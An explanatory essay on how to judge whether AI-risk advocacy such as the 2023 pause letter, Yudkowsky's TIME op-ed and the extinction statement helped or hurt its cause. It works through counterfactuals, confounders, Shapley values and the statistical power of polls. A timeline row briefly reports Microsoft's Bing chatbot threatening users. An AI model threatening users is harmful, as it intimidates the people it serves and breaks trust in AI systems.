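# How to tell whether an op-ed, open letter or protest about AI risk helped or hurt

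## The dispute over public warnings about AI, and why timing makes it hard to settle

AI risk advocacy is public action meant to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Advocates write op-eds, gather signatures for open letters, resign from AI companies and publicly explain why, and protest outside company offices. For many years a fairly small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors discussed the danger mostly among themselves. In 2023 some of them took it to the public, and people began to argue over whether that was wise. Even some people who fear AI think that particular warnings did harm.

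Much of the dispute concerns one open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, which the AI company OpenAI had just released. It wanted governments to force a pause if the labs refused. The labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The institute warned of machine-made propaganda, job losses, and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." The letter does not contain the word "extinction", although nearly everyone who has argued about it since treats it as a warning about extinction. The first thousand or so signatories included Elon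 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the count eventually passed 31,000.

### What supporters and critics say the letter did

No pause followed the letter. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said people were already anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites if they admitted it, and his main goal was "to legitimize this, to make people feel safe having the conversation." He said the letter had led to Senate hearings, politicians who were at ease with the subject, and polls in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

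Others have made much the same claim. The letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears," according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who signed it, told Analytics India Magazine that "the Overton window does seem to have shifted," meaning the range of opinions a society considers acceptable to voice. Holly Elmore, who organized the campaign group PauseAI US, was still making a similar argument three years later. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that the idea of a pause polled well after the letter, and that AI safety experts in Berkeley granted that the public saw the danger but told her the issue did not rank high among people's concerns.

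Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection AI, drew the opposite conclusion. He told Axios that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had undermined their credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need. "It hurts the cause," he said. Others attacked the motives behind the letter. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would give OpenAI's rivals time to catch up, and that many signatories worked for such rivals. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark denied that this was the purpose and said that Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute, had no part in drafting the letter. Some researchers whose work the letter cites also disowned it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that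 four of them issued a joint statement about "fearmongering and AI hype."

Much of this criticism makes no claim about the letter's effects. Spinellis complains that the letter was hypocritical, but a hypocritical letter can still persuade millions of people. Hoffman does claim an effect: he says the letter influenced how AI developers thought, and that this made the signatories' aims harder to reach. Tegmark also says the letter had an effect. Both men had a stake in the question, since Tegmark was judging his own work and Hoffman had helped found one of the companies that the letter asked to stop.

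Their claims are also compatible, since a letter could embolden senators and irritate engineers in the same week. To tell whether it did either, one has to know what else was happening at the time, and a great deal was happening in the spring of 2023.

### A crowded year

The letter is dated 22 March, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, marked its anniversary on that day, but the public learned of it a week later. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, described its contents on 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Anyone who looks for a jump in concern from 22 March onward is therefore including a week in which hardly anybody had read the letter.

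Also on 29 March, TIME published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had been warning about AI for some twenty years. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. If anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die." He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even at some risk of nuclear war.

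Yudkowsky spent the next two days answering people who took this for a call to violence, or for a proposal to use nuclear weapons first. He explained that he meant governments should accept the risk of nuclear retaliation by the other side. One reader commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was appalled that such a prominent member of the community was urging governments to commit in advance to military strikes. So the op-ed got attention at a high level and alarmed at least some people on Yudkowsky's own side, but we can't tell from this how many readers it persuaded or put off.

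Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposes no policy. The center wanted to make it easier to voice the gravest worries about AI and to show how many experts shared them. More than 350 people signed, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The organizers also took more care over the list than those of the pause letter had, confirming each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement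 Press Release* (2023). In March, the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared on the pause letter and then disappeared, and Perrigo could not establish that all the other names were genuine.

These texts try to persuade in very different ways. The letter mixes extinction-like fears with everyday ones and asks for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wrote about extinction and the use of force. The center's sentence warns of extinction and has famous signatories, but makes no demands. An advocate deciding what to publish next would want to know which of them changed people's minds, and in which direction, but the timing of events makes that hard to tell.

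| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | Collapse of FTX | The cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which many people who warn about AI belong. |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI opened its chatbot to the public. |
| Mid-February 2023 | Bing's threats | Users published conversations in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened them. |
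| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI released a markedly more capable model. |
| 29 March 2023 | Pause letter | The Future of Life Institute made public its call for a six-month halt. |
| 29 March 2023 | *TIME* op-ed | Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban, backed by force. |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google | Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made known that he had left and could now speak freely about its dangers. |
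| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing | Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate powerful AI models. |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement | The Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction. |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order | President Biden directed developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK summit | Governments met at Bletchley Park, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. |
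| 17–22 November 2023 | OpenAI board crisis | OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, and he returned within days. |

The pause letter came out fifteen days after GPT-4, on the same day as the op-ed. Hinton's departure from Google, the Senate hearing and the one-sentence statement all followed in May. The executive order came two days before the summit opened, and the leadership crisis at OpenAI began about two weeks after it closed.

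Suppose that a pollster asked Americans about AI in early March 2023 and again in mid-April, and found them more worried the second time. Tegmark could credit the letter, and an admirer of Yudkowsky could credit the op-ed. Someone who had spent the month trying out GPT-4 might say that using it was enough to make people uneasy. The two polls fit all three explanations equally well. Anyone who compares polls from before and after, and considers only one event, will credit that event with the effects of the others.

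### What would have happened anyway

An episode is one datable act of advocacy, such as the pause letter or the *TIME* op-ed. To claim that an episode had an effect is to compare two versions of history: the one that took place, and the one that would have unfolded without the episode. The second version is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, and this is the root of the whole difficulty. What a pollster can observe is a change over time, and that change has two parts:

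*observed change = effect of the episode + change that would have come anyway*

Suppose 40 percent of people were worried about AI before the letter and 50 percent afterward. If worry would have reached 48 percent without the letter, because of GPT-4 and everything else, then the letter added two points. If it would have reached 53 percent, the letter lowered worry by three points. Polls would show the same ten-point rise in either case. A public warning can also help its cause while worry falls, if worry would have fallen further without it.

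A mobilization gain is a rise in concern, support, participation or political action that an episode causes. A credibility loss is a fall that an episode causes in people's trust in those who warn about AI risk, or in their willingness to be associated with them. When Tegmark says that the polls changed after the letter, he reports a rise, but it was a mobilization gain only if the rise would have been smaller without the letter.

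A confounder is something else that affected the outcome around the same time as the episode, so that an observer can mistake its effect for the episode's. GPT-4 is the obvious one here. Its release gave the public something to worry about, and it was also part of the reason the institute published the letter. The institute took GPT-4 as the line that labs should not cross, and Tegmark described the model's abilities as a reason for acting at that time. Letters of this kind tend to appear when concern is already rising, so concern will usually be higher after them than before, even if nobody reads them.

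Aguirre's own anniversary essay, *The Pause Letter* (2024), supports both readings. It credits the letter with having "sparked a global debate," which would make the letter a cause. A few lines later it says the letter "represented the widespread and rapidly growing concern" about AI, which may make it closer to a symptom. The letter could be some of each, and supporters and critics disagree about the proportions.

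Confounders can just as easily make a warning seem to have damaged credibility. Bankman-Fried's disgrace hurt the reputation of effective altruism a few months before the pause letter appeared. If a survey in April 2023 had found that trust in people who warn about AI had dropped since the previous autumn, a critic might have blamed the letter, or Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes, for harm caused by the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The board crisis later that year poses the same problem, because many commentators took it for a fight between safety-minded directors and a company that wanted to move quickly.

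Dates can sometimes rule out a claimed effect. In its press release of 30 May, the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Those people had answered before the statement existed, so it cannot have produced that majority. It might still have strengthened their view or persuaded some of the others, but it is wrong to say that the public was unconcerned until the experts spoke up in May.

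Evaluators can also choose between counterfactuals. Yudkowsky's op-ed opens with the pause letter and argues that it asks for too little. If he would not have written the op-ed without the letter, or *TIME* would not have run it that week, then the reaction to the op-ed is partly an effect of the letter. Advocates also seldom choose between one particular warning and silence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction is the field's "least mobilising frame" and that people act on harms that are concrete and close to home. Someone who accepts this could agree that the one-sentence statement did more good than saying nothing and still call it a mistake, because a different sentence with the same signatures might have done better.

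### Effects on whom

Whether a warning helped or hurt also depends on which outcome is meant. The claims about 2023 concern four kinds of outcome, each with its own evidence. The first is public opinion, which includes what people tell pollsters about AI and what they do about it, from signing petitions to voting. The second is media coverage, including how much journalists write about the danger and whether they treat it as serious or silly. The third is policy, which includes hearings, orders, laws and treaties. Supporters of the pause letter have claimed partial credit for several of these. The fourth is the attitudes of AI researchers, which matter separately because researchers build the systems, officials ask them for advice, and a warning about AI is less convincing if the people who know the subject best ridicule it.

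One episode can help some of the four outcomes and hurt others. Tegmark's evidence comes from the public and politicians, while Hoffman's comes from developers, so judging the overall effect means deciding how to weigh worried voters against alienated engineers. The outcomes also take different amounts of time to appear. Newspapers respond within a day, while governments can take months. Seven months passed between the pause letter and the executive order, and Hinton's departure, the Senate hearing and the one-sentence statement all came in between. A loss of credibility could take longer still. If the warnings of 2023 came to look like a false alarm ten years later, the people who issued them would lose credibility then, when they might need a hearing even more. No survey from the summer of 2023 could have measured that loss.

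## Stating a claim that evidence could confirm or refute

Hardly any evidence could refute the claim that an open letter about AI risk "backfired". If a poll finds that the public became more worried about AI, the critic can reply that the letter put off engineers. If a survey finds that it didn't, the critic can say that the damage was in Congress or is yet to come. The claim that the letter shifted the Overton window is just as hard to refute. Such claims can be tested only if the people making them specify the episode, the alternative to it, the audience, the outcome and the time span.

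Medical researchers use almost the same list. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide for doctors who treat kidney transplant patients, breaks a clinical question into the patients, the intervention, the comparator and the outcome. Its example is an operation to remove a transplant patient's own kidneys. Researchers can test whether the operation "works" only after they specify which patients it is for, what other care it is compared with, and what it is supposed to prevent. A claim about an op-ed or letter also needs a time span, because the effect may fade within weeks.

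### Two vague claims, rewritten

Here are two things that people might say about Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME*, one friendly and one hostile, with the gaps filled in.

| | "The op-ed woke people up" | "The airstrike line made the whole field look unhinged" |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | *TIME* publishes the op-ed on 29 March 2023 | The op-ed includes the sentence about airstrikes |
| Alternative | No op-ed by Yudkowsky that spring, while the pause letter goes out as it did | The same op-ed on the same day, without that sentence |
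| Audience | US adults | Researchers who have published at a major machine-learning conference |
| Outcome | The share who favor an international halt is at least 2 points higher | The share willing to sign a public warning about extinction is at least 5 points lower |
| Time span | By the end of April 2023 | By the end of June 2023 |

Both claims could be true, and each states a minimum size for the effect. Without that minimum, a supporter could always say that the effect was real but too small for the study to detect. Someone who thinks the op-ed mainly got senators' attention can add a third claim about that, but will need evidence about senators to test it.

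The episode is hard to define because people encountered the *TIME* op-ed in different forms. Some read the whole piece, some saw only the sentence about airstrikes, and some heard a reporter read a line of it aloud at the White House. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) discusses a similar problem with "starting breastfeeding", which covers both mothers who continue for at least three months and mothers who stop sooner. The average effect of starting therefore depends on the mix of mothers in the study, and may not hold where the mix is different.

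Two episodes can also get mixed together, as they did in that press room. In a transcript dated 30 March (The White House, 2023), a reporter tells the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people want the government to regulate AI. She takes this to be about the pause letter and answers that a "comprehensive process" is under way and that the administration published a blueprint the previous October. The reporter then quotes an expert's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asks whether she agrees that this "does not sound good." Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the expert as Yudkowsky. People laugh. Jean-Pierre teases the reporter about his delivery, mentions the process again, and says that the White House has "seen the letter."

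The laughter doesn't clearly show that the op-ed lost credibility, though a critic could count it that way. The reporters may have been laughing at their colleague, and Jean-Pierre answered the question about the op-ed much as she had just answered the one about the letter, possibly without distinguishing the two.

Whether a warning had an effect can depend on the time span evaluated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett says that, by common sense, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. A public warning could likewise change only when something happens. Suppose the pause letter led senators to hold a hearing on AI in May 2023 that they would otherwise have held in September. An evaluator who stops at the end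 of May would find that the letter produced a hearing. One who stops at the end of the year would find only that it moved the hearing four months earlier, which may still be worthwhile.

### Compared with what?

Critics and defenders of the op-ed can disagree simply because they are comparing it with different alternatives. Suppose that 40 percent of Americans favored a halt at the end of June 2023, and that the figure would have been 38 percent with no op-ed, 43 percent with a milder one, 41 percent if *TIME* had held the op-ed for a month, and 40 percent if another author had written a similar piece instead. Then the op-ed raised support by two points compared with no op-ed, lowered it by three compared with a milder one, lowered it by one compared with a month's delay, and had no effect compared with a similar piece by someone else.

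In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop empty-handed, but not if the alternative was paying for the same cake. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, argues that causal claims always have this form: one thing rather than another causes one result rather than another. He argues that a claim that leaves several alternatives open is well defined only if it holds against all of them or none of them. By that test, "the op-ed hurt" is not well defined in the invented example, because the op-ed did worse than a milder one would have but better than silence. Some philosophers reject this as an account of causation, but an evaluator still has to name the alternative.

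The right alternative depends on who is asking. Yudkowsky, deciding whether to publish at all, needed to compare the op-ed with no op-ed, while his editors, deciding whether to cut the call for airstrikes, needed to compare it with a milder version. The editors would also have had to define "milder", since an op-ed without the airstrikes is a different article from one without the indefinite ban. Their comparison should also account for readership, since a milder op-ed might have drawn fewer readers, and perhaps no reporter would have quoted it at the White House.

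Publishing the op-ed later is also an alternative. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026), a paper on causal inference, cites a proposal to treat different starting times as different versions of one treatment. If the op-ed had appeared a month later, it would not have shared its first day with the pause letter, and it would have come out when Hinton was about to leave Google.

Factors other than the argument can greatly affect how many people see a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and his post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) calls it nearly identical to Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew far fewer views, and attributes the difference to reach and a changed political climate. That is plausible, but the two writers were different people who had left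 different companies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the timing contributed.

People easily forget that another author might have written a similar piece. If *TIME* would have run someone else's call for a ban that week, Yudkowsky's own effect was only the difference between his article's effect and the substitute's. Substitutes do exist; by Fortune's count, more senior people had made Coxon's point at least four times since 2023.

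### One op-ed or a whole campaign

Many claims about help and harm are broader than any single op-ed, letter or protest. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* considers what would follow if a long list of groups, including the Center for AI Safety and Pause AI, convinced the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. That argument is about years of lobbying by many organizations. It could be right even if a particular op-ed persuaded nobody, so even a perfect study of that op-ed would not settle it.

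People on the other side make equally broad claims. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in its 2024 strategy update that the reception of the op-ed had been a pleasant surprise and that the piece was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. But MIRI also cited a podcast interview Yudkowsky gave in February, the release of ChatGPT, the public statements of Hinton and Bengio, and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so it gave the op-ed only part of the credit. The traffic figure shows only that people opened the page.

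An evaluator cannot find the effect of a campaign by measuring each episode separately and adding up the results if episodes can substitute for one another or depend on one another to work.

### When two letters share the credit

In a hypothetical case, a Senate committee would hold a hearing in response to either of two open letters, A and B. Both letters appear and the hearing takes place. It would also have taken place if only one of the letters had appeared, but not if neither had.

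Write *v* for the result that a given set of letters would produce: 1 for a hearing and 0 for none. The marginal effect of a letter is the difference it makes when everything else stays as it was:

*marginal effect of A = v(A and B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0*

The marginal effect of B is also zero. Yet if neither letter had been written, there would have been no hearing. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

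Game theorists have a way to divide up the joint effect. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a number that we now call the Shapley value. Put the contributors in a random order, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time. Each contributor's value is the amount that it adds on joining, averaged over all the orders:

*Shapley value of A = average of [v(A and those before it) − v(those before it)]*

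Two letters can come in two orders. A adds one hearing if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, one half. B's is also one half. Shapley values always sum to the total, which here is one hearing.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, applies this to Newton and Leibniz. Either would have invented calculus without the other, so each has a marginal effect of zero and a Shapley value of half the invention. He treats harm the same way. If ten people each release a dangerous AI model, and a single release would have done all the damage, each person has a marginal effect of zero but a Shapley value of a tenth of the damage. The same would apply to ten alarming op-eds if any one of them was enough to damage the field's reputation.

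The two numbers are useful for different purposes. If letter B is certain to go out and certain to have its effect, letter A's marginal effect is zero, so A's organizers should spend their time on something else. A donor who wants to reward past work can use the Shapley value to divide the credit. Whether the letters mattered at all depends on their joint effect, which is 1.

Sempere would use Shapley values to choose projects as well. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund projects worth 10 each. If each looks only at marginal effects, both prefer the joint project, since each can claim all 15 units, and they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Shapley values avoid this, because each donor's share of the joint project is only 7.5. But the marginal effect is the better guide once the other party's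 choice is settled. If Bob has already paid irrevocably into the joint project, Alice adds 15 units by joining him and only 10 by funding a separate project, yet a Shapley share of 7.5 would lead her to choose the separate project.

Suppose instead that the committee ignores a single letter but responds to two. Then *v(A) = v(B) = 0* and *v(A and B) = 1*, so each letter has a marginal effect of 1. Both organizers can truthfully tell their donors that the hearing wouldn't have happened without them, and anyone who adds up their claims will count two hearings. The Shapley values are again one half each. In Shapley's own example, one person owns a left glove, another owns a right glove, and only a pair is worth a dollar, so each owner's value is 50 cents. Marginal effects can therefore distinguish two letters that could replace each other from two that were both indispensable, but Shapley values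 alone can't.

The events of spring 2023 may have included both a necessary cause and causes that could substitute for each other. Suppose that a hearing required the release of GPT-4 and at least one of the two letters. In four of the six possible orders of these three events, GPT-4 comes after at least one letter and completes the requirements, so its Shapley value is two-thirds and each letter's is one-sixth. Each letter still has a marginal effect of zero, while GPT-4's is 1.

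Neither number shows which letter actually led to the hearing. Suppose again that either letter would have been enough, but the senators scheduled the hearing after reading A, before B appeared. Most people would say that A caused the hearing and B did not. Philosophers call this preemption. The Shapley value still gives each letter half the credit, because it depends only on what each set of letters would have achieved. Finding out which letter the senators responded to would take emails, calendars or the memories of their staff. Both calculations also assume that somebody knows what each letter would have done alone, which is the hard part in real cases.

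### Fixing the claim before looking at the data

People tend to change what they count as success after the event. In September 2023, with no pause in sight, Aguirre told Axios he was fairly hopeful that the British government's summit process was the best chance of "slowing down" AI. Axios called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. Aguirre may have been making the best of the situation, as a campaigner should. But the letter failed if success meant a six-month pause, and may have succeeded if it meant a government process that could slow AI down. An evaluator who chooses between these definitions after seeing what happened is also choosing the verdict.

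With enough data, this can happen without anyone noticing. Researchers often call a result significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least that extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. Suppose that a letter did nothing whatever, and someone tests it on the four outcomes of opinion, coverage, policy and researchers' attitudes, in each of five audiences or countries. That makes 20 tests. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

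*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*

or about 64 percent. With three time spans there are 60 tests, and the chance is about 95 percent. Real comparisons overlap, because the same people answer several questions, so these figures are only approximate.

Such flukes can point either way. In the 20 tests, a supporter of the useless letter has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant gain, and a critic has the same chance of finding a significant loss. Both could report their results accurately and still disagree for years about whether the letter helped.

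The usual precaution is to write down one main comparison, with all five parts, and publish it before seeing the data. The researcher can still look at the other nineteen, but should report all of them and treat any surprise as a lead to follow up. Another option is to test each of the 20 at a stricter threshold of 0.25 percent. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at about 5 percent, but the study will miss more small, real effects.

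It is too late to do this perfectly for the events of 2023, because anyone who now writes a claim about the pause letter has probably seen some of the polls. They can still write down the claim before opening a survey or news archive they haven't examined. Someone who suspects from the old data that talk of airstrikes drove researchers away can also write that down now and test it on the next op-ed that mentions airstrikes.

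## What opinion polls can and cannot detect

Suppose a supporter of Yudkowsky's op-ed claims that it raised the share of Americans who favor an international halt by at least 2 points by the end of April 2023. The obvious test is to compare a poll from before the op-ed with one from after it. To have a good chance of detecting a 2-point change, a pollster would need to interview nearly 10,000 people each time, but most polls about AI interview between 1,000 and 3,500.

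### How large a change has to be

A pollster who interviews a random 1,000 people will get a slightly different answer from one who interviews another random 1,000. If half the country is worried about AI, one poll might find 48 percent and the next 51, though nobody has changed their mind. The standard error measures this scatter. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people,

*standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)*

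With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Pollsters usually report a margin of error of 1.96 standard errors, here 3.1 points, because about 95 samples in 100 will give a result within that distance of the true value.

A change between two polls contains the scatter of both:

*margin on the change = √(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points*

So chance alone could easily produce a rise from 50 to 54 percent.

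Anyone planning a study needs a larger figure than this. If opinion really moved by 4.4 points, about half of all pairs of polls would show a smaller change than that, and the pollster would miss the effect half the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention "usually" means 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent power. To reach it, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 needed for significance, or 2.8 in all:

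*minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 6.3 points*

Now imagine an op-ed that works very well. It raises worry among its readers by 10 points, and 2 percent of adults read it. The national change is

*0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2 points*

and the number of people needed in each poll to detect it is

*n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.8²/0.002² ≈ 980,000*

Nobody runs polls of that size. With two polls of 1,000 people, a pollster could reliably detect this op-ed's effect only if about 63 percent of adults read it.

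A flat poll does not show that an op-ed failed, but it makes claims of a large effect harder to defend. If two polls of 1,000 people give exactly the same result, the true change in opinion is probably between a fall of 4.4 points and a rise of 4.4. Anyone who says the op-ed transformed public opinion would then have to argue that something else pushed opinion back at the same time.

The 2 percent includes only readers, and many more people may hear about an op-ed from the news or from friends. If 20 percent of adults heard about it and their worry rose by an average of 2 points, the national change would be 0.4 points. That is twice as large, but a pollster would still need to survey about 245,000 people in each poll to detect it. The effects could also cancel out if the op-ed frightened some people into supporting a halt and convinced as many others that its supporters were cranks.

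Polls are less precise than the simple formula suggests, because pollsters give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which makes the estimates vary more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, while the simple formula gives 2.1. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey, meaning that the variance is 1.67 times that of a simple random sample. That design effect would raise the minimum detectable effect for two polls of 1,000 from 6.3 points to about 8.

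Interviewing the same people twice makes smaller changes detectable, because most people give the same answer both times and there are no chance differences between two samples. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8, a panel of 1,000 can detect a change of about 2.8 points, but detecting a change of 0.2 points would still take nearly 200,000 people. A better approach is to randomly assign some people to read the op-ed, measure its effect on them, and estimate its readership separately.

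### Whether two polls are comparable

The way pollsters ask a question can easily change the result by more than the sampling error. On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became public, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults. It first asked about a six-month pause, in a question that mentioned the letter's thousand signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity." Sixty-nine percent supported a pause and 13 percent opposed it. YouGov then asked how concerned respondents were that AI would cause the end of the human race.

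Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov asked about a third of a new sample of 1,000 the same pause question, word for word. This time 61 percent supported a pause and 19 percent opposed it. The margin of error on the change in support is only about 5 points, so a critic could report that a backlash cut support for a pause by 8 points in a week.

But YouGov had changed other things. In the first poll, people had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the second, they had just answered questions about nine ways humanity might end, including an asteroid and an alien invasion. The second sample contained only US citizens. Support may really have fallen, or people may have found AI less pressing after thinking about nuclear war.

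In the second poll, YouGov also tested wording by randomly giving each person one of three versions of the pause question. Support for a pause was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the letter's argument, and 60 percent with the letter's argument followed by its critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But each version went to only about 333 people, so the test could have missed a substantial effect. The smallest effect it could reliably detect was almost 11 points.

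Readers should also check when the interviews took place. Pew Research Center published a survey on partisan views of AI on 16 September 2026, the same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but the interviews had ended on 28 June. The figures therefore could not show the public's reaction to September's warnings, though a reader could easily have assumed they did.

How a poll recruits its sample also matters. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys and leaves out every poll that used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed. YouGov's panel is opt-in, which is a reason to be wary of the percentages it reports. Its trends may be more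 reliable, because a bias that stays the same from one poll to the next cancels out when we subtract one result from the other, but it is hard to check whether the bias has stayed the same.

### What repeated polls show

Pew Research Center has asked people, both before and after the events of 2023, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six readings. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent by the summer of 2023, and it has hardly moved since.

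YouGov has also repeated its question about the end of the human race, though less regularly. The 3 April poll and the one that began four days later both found 46 percent of respondents very or somewhat concerned. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found 43 percent among 1,989 adults. A year later the figure was 36 percent of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. It rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent that June, when YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,112 people. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the change between two polls is 5.7 points, and the 6-point rise is only just distinguishable from chance.

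Other pollsters ask whether AI does more harm than good. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Quinnipiac University's figure had risen 11 points in a year, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the September figure. Gallup (2026), which polls with Bentley University, found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, and Semafor reports Gallup's figures. YouGov (2026) has the latest figures on whether people expect AI's effects on society to be negative.

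| Series | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (1–7 Nov 2021), 38% (12–18 Dec 2022), 52% (31 Jul–6 Aug 2023), 51% (12–18 Aug 2024), 50% (9–15 Jun 2025), 52% (22–28 Jun 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (3 Apr 2023), 46% (7–11 Apr 2023), 43% (20 Nov 2023), 36% (27 Nov–3 Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (27–30 Jun 2025) |
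| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (Jun 2025), 46% (31 Mar–2 Apr 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sep 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) |

Pew's figures suggest that concern about AI did not rise between 2021 and mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release and before the pause letter. That comparison is slightly uncertain because the 2021 question was worded differently, calling AI "computer programs" and giving recognizing speech or pictures as examples. Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and summer 2023, so wording cannot explain the 14-point jump in concern between those polls. Chance cannot plausibly explain it either, because the 2023 poll sampled 11,201 people, according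 to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023).

But Pew did not ask the question between 18 December and 31 July. That gap includes more than three months before the letter, during which OpenAI released GPT-4, and four months after it, including all the events of May. The whole rise could have come before the letter's release on 29 March, or after it. YouGov's series on extinction can't help, because it starts five days after the release.

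If 2 percent of adults read a single op-ed and it converted every one of them, it would have raised the national figure by 2 points. Its readers alone could not have produced the 14-point rise. Most of the rise must have come from something that reached far more people, perhaps the news or chatbots themselves.

In YouGov's poll of 7–11 April, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. This is weak evidence that trying GPT-4 was enough to make people uneasy. But adults under 30 were also twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, so age could explain some of the difference if younger people used AI more.

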